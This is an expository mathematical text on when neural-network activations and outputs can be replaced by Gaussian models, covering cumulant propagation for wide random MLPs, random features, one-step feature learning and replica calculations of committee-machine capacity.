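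κ(h_i, h_i, h_j) = Cov(h_i², h_j) − 2E[h_i] Cov(h_i, h_j).

The right-hand side contains only covariances between different neurons, for which a truncated expansion is accurate.

A second adjustment applies when the chosen order K is odd. Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_j), are too large to ignore, so the algorithm also tracks the sum of those at order K + 1 as a single number. For K = 1, this sum is the total variance. In experiments without the two adjustments, the mean squared error stopped falling as the width grew.

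### The cost compared with sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that, for random weights, the mean squared error of the estimate is of order p^(−K). To reach a mean squared error of ε², the algorithm uses the smallest K for which p^(−K) is at most ε².

Tracking cumulants of order K requires storing about p^K numbers and multiplying them by the weight matrices, which takes about p^(K+1) operations. Since K must be a whole number, the number of operations can be as high as p²/ε². Sampling also takes about p²/ε² operations, because it needs 1/ε² runs of about p² operations each. The basic algorithm is therefore guaranteed only to match sampling in the number of operations.

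The improvement comes from storing the cumulants of order three and above in factorised form, as combinations of smaller arrays. This saves a factor of p without changing the estimate, so the cost is of order p/ε², compared with p²/ε² for sampling. (The paper writes n for the width.)

The theorem assumes that:

1. all layers, including the input and output, have width p, and the number of layers is fixed as p grows;
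2. the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/p, and the error is an average over draws of the weights;
3. the activation functions are polynomials;
4. ε² is at most of order 1/p², but does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/p.

At a width of 256, an ε² of 1/p² corresponds to the accuracy of about 65,000 samples, so the guaranteed gain applies to fairly precise estimates. The third assumption excludes ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended to general activation functions.

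### Experiments with ReLU networks

The experiments use ReLU networks and treat averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true values. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reach the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the factorised versions are about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improves on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

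The mean squared error fell roughly like p^(−K) at large widths, as predicted, but in narrow networks a higher K could make the estimate worse. Results were similar for tanh and for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that was not seriously optimized.

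The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the fourth hidden layer with a function that is 1 when the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean is a probability. They compared the algorithm at K = 3 with sampling that used about 5,700 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. An event with probability far below 1/5,700 usually doesn't occur in that many samples, so sampling can't give a useful estimate. The algorithm's relative error was still below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,700, and it remained the best of the tested methods until they were nearly 10,000 times lower.

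One of the other methods estimated the mean and variance of each pre-activation from the samples, then calculated the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. This was better than counting events but worse than methods that included the third cumulant. The Edgeworth series suggests why, since a skewness of 0.02 changes P(Z ≤ t) by at most about 0.13 percentage points for any t but raises P(Z > 5) by about 41%. At low enough probabilities, none of the methods did much better than always guessing zero.

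### Deeper and trained networks

Cumulant propagation works less well in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers, its mean squared error relative to the output variance is at most a constant times (L/p)^K, and their experiments roughly match this. Sampling's error, relative to the same variance, does not grow with depth. Cumulant propagation at K = 4 was already less accurate than sampling with eight hidden layers of width 256.

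ARC launched a public contest in June 2026 to find better methods. The first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive.

Cumulant methods did much better in this second phase. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes an entry, with code written by Anthropic's model Claude, that beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on a score combining error and computation. Covariance propagation had a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10^(−6). Adding third cumulants reduced it to 4.5 × 10^(−8), with about 21 times as much computation, and adding an approximation to the fourth cumulants halved that error. Ignoring the skewness of the pre-activations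 in just the last layer made the error ten times as large. So non-Gaussian corrections can matter even for an average output, if the estimate has to be precise enough.

Trained networks are harder to handle because the algorithm relies on random weights to keep most higher cumulants small. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important after training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, with four hidden layers of width 8, to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on sampled inputs. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees cover random networks and not partly trained ones.

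## Replacing hidden activations by Gaussians when only the output weights are trained

In a random features model, the hidden weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. This is the simplest kind of trained two-layer network, and the one with the firmest proofs that replacing the hidden activations with Gaussians preserves the training and test errors.

Given n examples with inputs x_j and labels y_j, training chooses the output weights that minimise

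Σ_j ℓ(f(x_j); y_j) + Σ_i r(a_i).

The loss ℓ compares the output f with the label y. Examples are the squared loss (f − y)²/2 and, for labels of ±1, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yf)). The penalty r discourages large weights. Ridge regression uses the squared loss with the penalty λa²/2. The training error is the minimum divided by p, and the test error is an average over new inputs. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that both errors tend to the same limits if we replace the hidden activations by Gaussian variables in both training and testing.

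### The Gaussian substitute

In the proportional regime, where p, d and n grow together, the usual substitute for the activation σ(w_i·x) is

b_i = c_0 + c_1 w_i·x + c_* ξ_i.

This is the substitute from Hu and Lu's central limit theorem, with new noise ξ_i for each example and a constant c_0 for activation functions with nonzero mean. The noise has variance c_*² = E[σ(z)²] − c_0² − c_1². As calculated earlier, ReLU has mean c_0 ≈ 0.399 and mean square 0.5. Its linear coefficient c_1 = E[zσ(z)] is half of E[z²], or 0.5. This gives c_*² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091 and c_* ≈ 0.301.

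The Gaussian substitute describes a single neuron poorly. A ReLU neuron with pre-activation −2 has activation 0, whereas its substitute is −0.60 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. But the equivalence concerns the errors of the whole network, which depend on the means and covariances. The means agree exactly, and the covariances of different neurons agree apart from the small non-linear terms discussed earlier. Wen and colleagues absorb the part of these terms that adds up across neurons into the constant term.

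A weighted sum of the substitutes is a constant plus a linear function of x plus noise. If the equivalence holds, a random features model in the proportional regime can therefore learn only the linear part of its target. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) states that the error of ridge regression on random features is bounded below by the error of the best linear predictor. If the labels are sign(t·x) for a fixed unit vector t, the linear part accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance, so the mean squared error stays above 0.36 for any fixed ratios of p and n to d.

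### Why the theorem for fixed weights is not enough

The central limit theorem for fixed output weights compares the outputs of two models with the same output weights. Training gives the two models different weights, because it fits one set to the true activations and the other to their Gaussian substitutes. Both sets also depend on the training examples, and the output on those examples is not Gaussian, as the earlier experiment with 1,800 examples showed.

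The shape of that output has a simple explanation. Leave out one example, train on the others, and let m be the resulting network's output on the example that was missing. Putting the example back moves the output from m to approximately the number z that minimises

ℓ(z; y) + (z − m)²/(2γ).

The number γ measures how easily the weights adapt to one more example. For the squared loss, z = (m + γy)/(1 + γ), so training on the example moves its output from m part of the way towards its label y. The output m is nearly Gaussian because the weights that produced it do not depend on that example, but the label need not be Gaussian. With labels of ±1 and γ = 1, the trained output is the average of a nearly Gaussian variable and a two-valued one. A weaker penalty makes γ larger, which fits the finding that the outputs became less Gaussian as the penalty shrank.

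### Swapping one example at a time

Hu and Lu base their proof on the network that leaves out one example. They define a chain of n + 1 training problems, in which problem k uses substitutes for the first k examples and true activations for the rest. Problem 0 is the real network and problem n is the Gaussian model. Let Φ_k be the minimum of the training objective in problem k. The argument then goes as follows:

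1. Problems k − 1 and k differ only in example k. Both add one example to the same smaller problem, which leaves out example k.
2. Adding an example changes the minimum by at most a power of log p, and so changes the training error Φ/p by about 1/p. For a smooth test function of the training error, the second-order effects are of order 1/p², and all n of them together are of order 1/p. Only the average difference between Φ_k and Φ_{k−1} can cause trouble.
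3. Adding the example raises the minimum by approximately min_z [ℓ(z; y) + (z − m)²/(2γ)], with an error of about 1/√p. The number γ is nearly the same for the activations and the substitutes.
4. The output m uses weights that do not depend on example k, so the theorem for fixed weights applies. It covers m jointly with the teacher's pre-activation t·x, which determines the label. The average increase therefore differs between the two problems by at most polylog(p)/√p, where polylog(p) grows no faster than some power of log p.
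5. One swap changes the average of the test function by at most polylog(p)/p^(3/2). Since n is proportional to p, all the swaps together change it by at most polylog(p)/√p.

For any number c and any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that the real training error is at least 2ε away from c is then at most the probability that the Gaussian model's training error is at least ε away from c, plus polylog(p)/(ε√p). The same holds with the two models exchanged, so if one training error converges to a constant, the other converges to the same constant. The bound can't be calculated for a network of a particular width because the power of log p is unspecified.

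The test error needs a further argument, since two sets of weights can have the same training error but predict differently. On a new input, the limiting test error depends on two numbers, the variance of the output and its covariance with t·x. Hu and Lu add τ times one of these numbers to the training objective, with τ small. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ, at τ = 0, equals that number for the trained weights. The swapping argument also applies to the modified objectives, so these derivatives have the same limits in both models, provided that the limit of the Gaussian model's minimum is differentiable at τ = 0.

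The last step is to apply the central limit theorem to the new input. To allow for discontinuous predictions such as a sign, this step uses a version of the theorem with an error of polylog(p)/p^(1/8). At a width of p = 10,000, p^(−1/8) is still 0.32.

The proof requires a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, as well as the odd activation function. Later work by Montanari and Saeed allows nonconvex losses and penalties, according to *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025), which also lists proofs for deep random features. The same paper reports that all of these results allow at most weak correlation between features or between training points.

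### Simulations and trained image generators

The Gaussian model is already accurate at moderate sizes. Hu and Lu simulated networks with d = 200 and n = 600 at various widths and averaged over 100 trials. They tested regression with ReLU neurons, squared loss and a linear teacher, and classification with tanh neurons, logistic loss and labels given by the sign of t·x. In both tasks, the training and test errors were very close to those of the Gaussian model and to the theoretical curves. The regression results support their expectation that the equivalence also holds for ReLU.

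Goldt and colleagues tried much less regular features. They used image generators, which are networks that turn a vector of independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, and treated the pixels as the hidden activations. A teacher network assigned the labels from the generator's Gaussian input instead of from the picture. Goldt and colleagues estimated the covariances of the pixels with one another and with that input by sampling, and their theoretical predictions used only these covariances.

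In one test, the generator was a convolutional network trained on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-100. The learner applied random sign features to the pixels and fitted the output weights by logistic regression. The predicted test errors matched the simulations for several numbers of features and examples.

Another test trained all the weights of a network with two hidden neurons, not only the output weights, using a new image at every step. The images came from real NVP, a generator with about 6.3 million parameters that was trained on CIFAR-10. Here the Gaussian sums were the two pre-activations, each a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values. Throughout training, the predicted test error agreed very well with the error from a single run.

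The pictures in these tests were fairly realistic, but the labels were unrealistic because they depended on one or two weighted sums of Gaussian numbers. Wen and colleagues review work on inputs that form several clusters. For such inputs, a single Gaussian with the right covariance can predict the wrong errors if the teacher's direction is correlated with the clusters.

### Width and data that grow like d²

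The equivalence can fail outside the proportional regime, even with independent Gaussian inputs. Wen and colleagues study random features when p and n both grow like d². In this regime, a label that depends on a single direction can make the output non-Gaussian, as in their experiment described earlier.

Their simplest example replaces the random features by all d(d + 1)/2 quadratic ones, namely H_2(x_i) for every input entry and x_i x_j for every pair. The label is H_2(g) with g = t·x, and there is no label noise. Every weighted sum of the features has the form x·Bx/√2 minus its mean, for some symmetric matrix B. Ridge regression finds a B that consists of two parts:

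- α times the matrix t tᵀ, for some number α;
- a remainder whose largest eigenvalue tends to zero.

By the eigenvalue criterion for quadratic forms, the remainder contributes a Gaussian variable. The prediction on a new input is therefore approximately

α (g² − 1)/√2 + sG,

where G is a standard Gaussian independent of g and s is the size of the remainder. The first term is a centred chi-squared variable, and it does not disappear as d grows.

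In the Gaussian model, the label is a standard Gaussian G_1 and the prediction is αG_1 + sG. The means and covariances are the same as before, so the mean squared error is (1 − α)² + s² in both models, but the frequency of sign errors differs. If α = s, the label and prediction have correlation 0.71, and their signs disagree 25% of the time in the Gaussian model but about 29% of the time in the original model. In the original model, always predicting a negative label is only slightly worse. It is wrong 32% of the time, because H_2(g) is positive only when |g| exceeds 1. In the Gaussian model, a constant prediction would be wrong half of the time.

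Treating g as the Gaussian variable and computing the label from it works in the proportional regime, but here it makes the Gaussian model's prediction worse. Since g is uncorrelated with every quadratic feature, joint Gaussianity would make g independent of them, and under the model, the network would learn nothing.

The failure also depends on the losses. Wen and colleagues trained ReLU networks with d = 50 on 1,250 examples, using either 1 + 2H_2(t·x) + H_3(t·x) as the labels or a random polynomial with the same amounts of variance in degrees two and three, spread over all directions. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for both kinds of labels. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), and tested with either the squared loss or the fraction of wrong signs.

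| Training loss | Test loss | Label depends on one direction | Random polynomial label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Equivalence holds | Equivalence holds |
| Squared | Wrong signs | Fails | Equivalence holds |
| Hinge | Squared | Fails | Equivalence holds |
| Hinge | Wrong signs | Fails | Equivalence holds |

When the labels depend on one direction, the equivalence thus holds only if the training and test losses are both squared. Much of the earlier theory concerns ridge regression with squared test error, so it is easy to mistake this case for evidence that the equivalence holds in general.

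### A Gaussian model conditioned on the direction

Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping the true value of g and replacing only the rest. The new substitute for the activation of neuron i is

c_0 + c_1 (w_i·t) g + c_2 (w_i·t)² H_2(g) + a Gaussian part independent of g,

and the label is still the original function of g. For a given g everything is Gaussian, so the usual mathematical tools remain available. The only non-Gaussian ingredient is H_2(g), and its coefficients follow a fixed pattern across the neurons. If the label depends on s directions instead of one, there are s(s + 1)/2 such ingredients.

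When the output weights are of order one, the H_2(g) terms contribute at most about √p/d to the output. By the earlier bound for the quadratic part, this contribution vanishes in the proportional regime but not when p grows like d².

Wen and colleagues prove that, when measured by smooth test functions, the training errors of the network and the conditional model differ by at most d^(−c) for some unspecified c > 0. Under further conditions, the test errors also converge to each other. The proof again swaps one example at a time, but in two rounds with an intermediate model between them.

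Its assumptions don't cover all the experiments. The activation function must be a polynomial, and its linear coefficient c_1 must shrink like a small power of 1/d. These conditions exclude ReLU, and the smoothness conditions exclude the hinge loss, but the conditional model's predictions matched the simulations in every case in the table.

The correction also changes the predicted critical width for binary classification, above which some choice of output weights gives every training example the right sign. With d = 50, about 1,125 examples, and labels that depended on one direction, the conditional model predicted this width accurately, but the purely Gaussian model did not.

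The conditional model reduces to the ordinary one if the label depends only on terms of degree two and higher and each of these terms is nearly Gaussian. When p and n grow faster than d², one also has to condition on higher-degree terms.

### One gradient step on the hidden weights

A single special direction can also enter through the hidden weights. Suppose that before fitting the output weights, we take one step of gradient descent on the hidden weights with the squared loss. If the initial output is small, the gradient for neuron i is approximately

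−(a_i/√p) (1/n) Σ_j y_j σ′(w_i·x_j) x_j.

Replacing the slope σ′ by its average c_1 turns this into −(c_1 a_i/√p) v, with v = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j, so all neurons move along the same direction v. Ba and colleagues prove that the gradient is close to a rank-one matrix and that v is aligned with the linear part of the target.

After the step, the pre-activation of neuron i is approximately w_i·x + r_i κ. Here κ is the component of x along v, and r_i is proportional to a_i and to the learning rate. Since κ is the same for every neuron, it is a common factor, like the shared g in the earlier example of correlated sign neurons. Papers define the learning rate in different ways, so it is easier to compare them by the typical size of r_i, written here as p^(α−1/2):

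- At α = 0 the shifts are of order 1/√p. Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds, even after several such steps. One step improves on the initial random features, but the network still cannot beat the best linear predictor.
- At α = 1/2 the shifts are of order one. For certain targets, Ba and colleagues prove that the network then does better than any linear predictor.

Between these two cases, the equivalence fails one degree at a time as α grows. Averaged over the rest of the input, the activation of neuron i contains a term proportional to (r_i κ)^ℓ for every degree ℓ with c_ℓ ≠ 0. Suitable output weights of order one can make these terms add up to √p r^ℓ = p^(1/2 + ℓ(α−1/2)), where r is the typical size of r_i. This sum does not vanish if α is at least (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ), so the quadratic term appears at α = 1/4 and the cubic term at α = 1/3. At a width of 10,000, these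 thresholds correspond to shifts r of about 0.1 and 0.2.

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) reports that earlier work found changes in the training and test errors at exactly these values of α. The same count applies to the quadratic scaling of the previous example, where w_i·t plays the role of r_i and its size, 1/√d, is of order p^(−1/4).

### The full-sized step

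At α = 1/2, terms of every degree matter. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, treat this case with a conditional Gaussian model. They start from equal output weights, so that r_i is the same number r for all neurons. The substitute for neuron i is

μ_0(κ) + μ_1(κ) w_i·x + μ_2(κ) ξ_i,

which has the same form as for random features, except that the three constants now depend on κ. They are the mean, the linear coefficient and the remaining standard deviation of σ(z + rκ), where z is the Gaussian part of the pre-activation.

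For erf(z/√2) neurons whose weight vectors have length one apart from the shift, the first two constants are μ_0(κ) = erf(rκ/2) and μ_1(κ) = 0.56 exp(−r²κ²/4). With r = 1, the mean activation triples from 0.28 to 0.84 as κ quadruples from 0.5 to 2. The network can use this non-linear dependence on κ through its choice of output weights, but it remains linear in all other directions.

Cui and colleagues simulated tanh networks with p = d = 2,000 and a tanh target. Without the gradient step, the trained network was a linear function along the target's direction. After a large step computed from 5,000 examples, it followed the curved target closely.

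How well the step works depends on how closely v aligns with the target's direction t. For labels sign(t·x), the formula of Cui and colleagues gives a correlation between v and t of 0.62 if the step uses d examples, and 0.78 if it uses 2.5d. For labels H_2(t·x), the average of yx is zero, so v contains only noise and its correlation with t is zero.

Their formula for the test error matches simulations closely, but its derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The derivation also treats the rest of the updated hidden weights as having no preferred directions. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) gives a rigorous analysis and finds that the covariance of these weights depends on direction. Ignoring this dependence becomes accurate when the number of examples used for the gradient step grows slightly faster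 than d, as d^(1+ε) for some ε > 0. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the conditional equivalence to inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

Ba et al. and Cui et al. compute the gradient step on one set of examples and fit the output weights on another. The hidden weights are then independent of the second set, so the methods for fixed hidden weights apply. Ba et al. note that using the same data twice would make the analysis much harder.

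Moniri and Hassani describe how a second step changes the matrix of hidden weights. If the two steps have exponents α_1 and α_2, both below 1/2, the second step adds at most α_2/(1/2 − α_1) new directions, rounded down. For example, it adds at most three when α_1 = 0.4 and α_2 = 0.3. When the second step uses fresh examples, it still learns only directions along which the target has a linear part.

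Reusing the first batch removes this restriction if the steps are large enough. The value of κ on a reused example depends on that example's own label, because the label was used to compute v. The second gradient therefore contains averages of x times powers of y, which can reveal a direction that the average of yx misses. For instance, the cube of H_3(t·x) has a linear part, although H_3(t·x) itself does not.

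## The Gaussian step in statistical-physics theories of learned hidden weights

When training also adjusts the hidden weights, they depend on the data in ways that are hard to follow step by step. Statistical physicists often skip the training process and work out what a typical weight configuration looks like among all those that fit the data. Most of these calculations apply the central limit theorem to the outputs of several such configurations on the same random input. The reliability of this step depends on the width p relative to the input dimension d and the number of examples n.

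### Committee machines and storage capacity

A committee machine is a two-layer network with sign neurons and output weights of 1. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of f, which is the majority value. In a tree committee machine, each neuron receives its own block of d/p inputs, while in a fully connected one, every neuron receives all d inputs.

The storage capacity measures how much arbitrary data a network can fit. The data are n random inputs, each labeled by a coin toss, and α is the number of examples per hidden weight. In a large network, some choice of weights almost certainly gets every label right if α is below a critical value α_c, and almost certainly none does if α is above it. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) derives α_c = 2 for a single sign neuron from Ludwig Schläfli's exact counting argument.

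Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same value in the 1980s by a route that extends to networks. Let V be the fraction of all weight configurations that fit the data. Its average over data sets is 2^(−n) for every n, because any fixed configuration gets each random label right half of the time. This average reveals nothing about the capacity, since a few unusual data sets with a large V dominate it. Gardner therefore averaged ln V, using the replica method:

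1. For a whole number m, V^m is the probability that m randomly chosen configurations, called replicas, all fit the same data.
2. The examples are independent. For given replicas, the probability that all of them fit the data is the probability that all of them get one random example right, raised to the power n.
3. This leads to a formula in m, which one extends to fractional m. As m goes to zero, (V^m − 1)/m tends to ln V.

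Step 3 has no general justification, so the results below are heuristic unless stated otherwise.

### Where the votes become jointly Gaussian

The central limit theorem enters in step 2. Take two replicas of a tree machine with weight vectors of length one, and let q be the overlap, the scalar product of the two weight vectors that belong to the same neuron. On a random Gaussian input, that neuron's pre-activations in the two replicas have correlation q. By the arcsine formula, its two votes have covariance (2/π) arcsin q. Different neurons see separate inputs, so their pairs of votes are independent. The multidimensional central limit theorem then makes the two outputs jointly Gaussian with correlation

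ρ = (2/π) arcsin q.

At q = 0.9, a single neuron's output differs between the two replicas on 14% of inputs. Its outputs in the two replicas have correlation 0.71, so the majority output of the hidden neurons differs on 25% of inputs.

The calculation now depends only on the overlaps between replicas. The volume of weight configurations with given overlaps has a known formula, and the probability of fitting an example is a Gaussian integral. The calculation has the same form as for a single neuron, except that ρ replaces q in the part that involves the data.

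Other activation functions only change the formula for ρ. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, point out that the covariance of the outputs is the kernel of a random network with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged, because it involves one random input and two weight vectors instead of one random weight vector and two inputs. They let the width grow only after d and n have gone to infinity, so the theory describes networks with many neurons but far more input dimensions and examples.

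### Why smooth neurons have a finite capacity

Suppose that any two typical solutions have the same overlap q, an assumption called replica symmetry. The average of ln V per weight is then the minimum over q of a function whose leading terms near q = 1 are

1/(2(1 − q)) − α/(4(1 − ρ)).

The first term comes from the geometry of the weights and the second from the data. For a single neuron, ρ equals q. If α is below 2, the first term dominates as q approaches 1 and the minimum is finite. If α is above 2, the function falls to minus infinity, so no solutions are left.

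For a smooth activation function, the Hermite expansion gives 1 − ρ ≈ D(1 − q) near q = 1, with

D = Σ_k k c_k² / Σ_k c_k²,

where both sums start at k = 1. D is the average degree of the expansion, weighted by variance. The two terms still diverge at the same rate, and they balance at α = 2D. A linear function has D = 1. For ReLU with balanced output weights, D is π/(π − 1), which gives a capacity of 2.93.

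For sign neurons, c_k² falls off so slowly that D is infinite. Near q = 1, the formula for ρ gives 1 − ρ ≈ (2/π)√(2(1 − q)), so the data term diverges only like 1/√(1 − q) and never dominates. Because the sign function jumps, reducing 1 − q by a factor of 100 reduces the share of changed votes only by a factor of 10. Tiny changes to the weights can therefore still change the labels, and the capacity per weight grows without limit as the tree gets wider.

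Replica symmetry fails when the solutions form clusters, because two solutions from one cluster then overlap more than two from different clusters. For ReLU trees this happens above α = 1.72. Giorgio Parisi's remedy lets the overlap take two values, then three, and eventually a continuous range. Annesi and colleagues carried this through for trees with four smooth or piecewise linear activation functions:

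| Activation function | One overlap | Two overlaps | Continuous range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf(z) | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

An infinitely wide tree of ReLU neurons thus stores only about a third more per weight than a single neuron. The values in the last column are exact only if the replica method is exact. Annesi and colleagues also extrapolate to find the capacity, using an unproven scaling law near the transition.

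### How far the Gaussian step holds for sign neurons

A sign committee of finite width has finite capacity, and the Gaussian approximation breaks down before α reaches it. Two replicas whose outputs have correlation ρ differ in p(1 − ρ)/2 votes on average. The Gaussian step works only if this number is large, as with random sign networks at two inputs one degree apart. In Urbanczik's form of the condition, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the replicas' outputs must be much larger than 1/p.

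Under replica symmetry, the Gaussian theory suggests a capacity of order √p. This is wrong, because Mitchison and Durbin proved in 1989 that the capacity of trees grows no faster than ln p. With two overlaps, the larger one, q, approaches 1 much faster, with 1 − q shrinking roughly like exp(−cα²) for some constant c. The approximation then holds only while α is much smaller than √(ln p). This suggests a capacity of at least order √(ln p), which is compatible with the bound.

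Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, found the constant by counting instead of measuring volumes. An internal representation is the list of all hidden votes on all training examples. They counted the lists that give the right labels and that some choice of weights can produce. In a wide tree, the logarithm of their number, divided by the number of weights, is

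ln p − π²α²/256,

up to a correction of order ln α. It reaches zero at

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(ln p).

At a width of p = 10,000, the formula gives α of about 15. It is only a guide at such widths, because ln α = 2.7 is not negligible next to ln p = 9.2. Monasson and Zecchina also found that their replica-symmetric solution is slightly unstable at finite width, but the instability shrinks like 1/p.

### Fully connected committees

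In a fully connected committee, all neurons receive the same input, so the votes within one replica are no longer independent. Urbanczik assumes interchangeable neurons whose weight vectors have pairwise overlaps of order 1/p, and reports that the replicas' outputs are still jointly Gaussian in the limit. Only their covariances change, because correlations of order 1/p add up, as in the earlier example of equal correlations.

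At capacity, the network makes use of this. The weight vectors of any two neurons have an overlap of about −1/p, so all p vectors add up to zero. The linear part of the output, which otherwise carries 64% of the variance, then disappears. With the linear terms gone, the correlation between two replicas is (arcsin q − q)/(π/2 − 1), and near q = 1 the distance 1 − ρ is larger than in a tree by a factor of π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. The capacity grows by the same factor. Urbanczik obtains

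α_c ≈ (16/(π − 2)) √(ln p),

or about 43 at a width of 10,000.

The linear part is a disadvantage here because it makes the committee behave like a single neuron, which can store only two examples per weight. When the weight vectors are orthogonal, a single neuron whose weight vector is their sum agrees with the committee on about 80% of random inputs, however wide the committee is. When the weight vectors sum to zero, no single neuron predicts the committee's answer better than guessing.

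This result is also heuristic. Urbanczik derives an upper bound from the volume of solutions. Counting internal representations should by definition give a lower bound, but it gives the same number. The two bounds could be equal only if both were tight, so the symmetry assumptions are probably not exact at finite width. Urbanczik expects the error not to affect the leading term.

### Widths proportional to the number of examples

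Committee theories take the width to be much smaller than n, whereas the Gaussian process limit takes it to be much larger. Pacelli and colleagues study the intermediate case, where n and p grow in proportion. The training data are fixed and need not be random. The network is Bayesian, with independent Gaussian priors on all weights, and conditioning on the labels changes the distribution of both the hidden and output weights.

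The Gaussian step here concerns a sum over training examples instead of neurons. Suppose that the output weights have variance 1 and that σ has mean zero. The goal is the joint distribution of the outputs at the n training inputs before the labels are known. It follows from the average of exp(i Σ_j t_j f(x_j)) for arbitrary numbers t_1, …, t_n:

1. The neurons are independent under the prior, so this average is the p-th power of the average for one neuron.
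2. Averaging over that neuron's output weight gives exp(−u²/2), with u = (1/√p) Σ_j t_j σ(w·x_j).
3. All n terms of u share the same random w. Pacelli and colleagues use the Breuer–Major theorem for unequal terms, described earlier, to treat u as Gaussian with variance v = (1/p) Σ_{j,k} t_j t_k K(x_j, x_k), where K is the kernel of the infinitely wide network.
4. The average of exp(−u²/2) is then (1 + v)^(−1/2), and the full average is (1 + v)^(−p/2).

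If n stays fixed while p grows, the formula tends to the Gaussian process limit. If n is proportional to p, it describes a Gaussian process multiplied by a shared random factor √g, where g is distributed as the average of the squares of p standard Gaussians. Pacelli and colleagues relate the formula to Student's t-processes.

At a width of 10,000, g typically differs from 1 by only 1.4%, which would hardly show in a single output. But all n labels carry information about the same factor, and together they can move it by an amount of order one. If the network fits the labels exactly, the most likely value is

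g = ½ [ 1 − n/p + √( (1 − n/p)² + 4 s n/p ) ], with s = (1/n) yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y is the vector of labels and K the kernel matrix of the training inputs. The number s compares the size of the labels with what the Gaussian process would produce, and averages 1 for labels drawn from that process. With n = p and s = 0.25, for example, g is 0.5.

The kernel of the trained network is the old kernel multiplied by g. The average prediction at a new input does not change, because g cancels. The variance of the prediction is g times that of the Gaussian process. A finite network therefore has a lower expected squared error than an infinitely wide one if s is below 1, and a higher one if s is above 1. The hidden weights adapt to the data, but this changes the kernel only in its overall scale.

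Pacelli and colleagues tested the formula on networks with erf neurons, training all the weights by gradient descent with added noise. The networks performed regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and MNIST handwritten digits, both with 784 pixels. Each test error was averaged over 450 states of the network. The error rose steadily with width when s was below 1 and fell steadily when s was above 1. Stronger penalties on the output weights lowered the test error at every width, as the theory predicts, and made it depend less on width.

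The result is a conjecture. Step 3 must fail for some choices of t. For example, if only t_1 is non-zero, u is a multiple of a single activation, which is not Gaussian. The formula then gives one output an excess kurtosis of 6/p, while the exact value for erf(z/√2) neurons is 2.4/p. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such choices have a negligible effect on the final integral. They also don't expect the theory to apply when n is so large that the network cannot fit the labels.

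Barbier and colleagues report that a related conjecture, which concerns Gaussian inputs, labels from a teacher network, and n proportional to d, has now been proved. *Statistical physics of deep learning* explains that networks of proportional width effectively reduce to linear models in this regime. The limit on what they can learn is therefore similar to the one for random features.

### As many examples as weights

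To learn more than the linear part, a network of width proportional to d needs more data. Barbier and colleagues let n grow like d², so the number of examples is proportional to the number of hidden weights. A teacher network with random weights labels Gaussian inputs, with some noise. The student has the same architecture and is given the distribution of the teacher's weights and the noise level. It predicts by averaging the network's output over the posterior, the distribution of weights given the data, which gives the lowest possible mean squared error. Giving the student the output weights as well makes no difference at leading order, because there are only p of them, compared with pd hidden weights.

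The central assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and of networks with weights drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian at a new input x. The committee calculation used the same assumption, but there the width was much smaller than d, and the neurons in a tree were independent because they had separate inputs. The theorems for fixed weights and random inputs make the assumption plausible for nearly orthogonal weights, but they do not prove it, because the replica calculation integrates over all weight configurations.

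If the outputs are jointly Gaussian, only their covariances matter. For two configurations with hidden weights w_i and w_i′ of length one, the Hermite expansion gives a covariance of

Σ_{k≥1} c_k² Q_k, with Q_k = (1/p) Σ_{i,j} a_i a_j (w_i·w_j′)^k.

The data determine these terms in order of degree:

- The linear term depends on one vector with d entries. With d² examples, the student learns it completely.
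- The quadratic term depends on a symmetric matrix with about d²/2 entries. The student learns this matrix gradually as n/d² increases, and can do so without identifying any single neuron of the teacher.
- The terms of degree three and above involve d³ or more numbers. The student can learn them only by aligning its own neurons with the teacher's.

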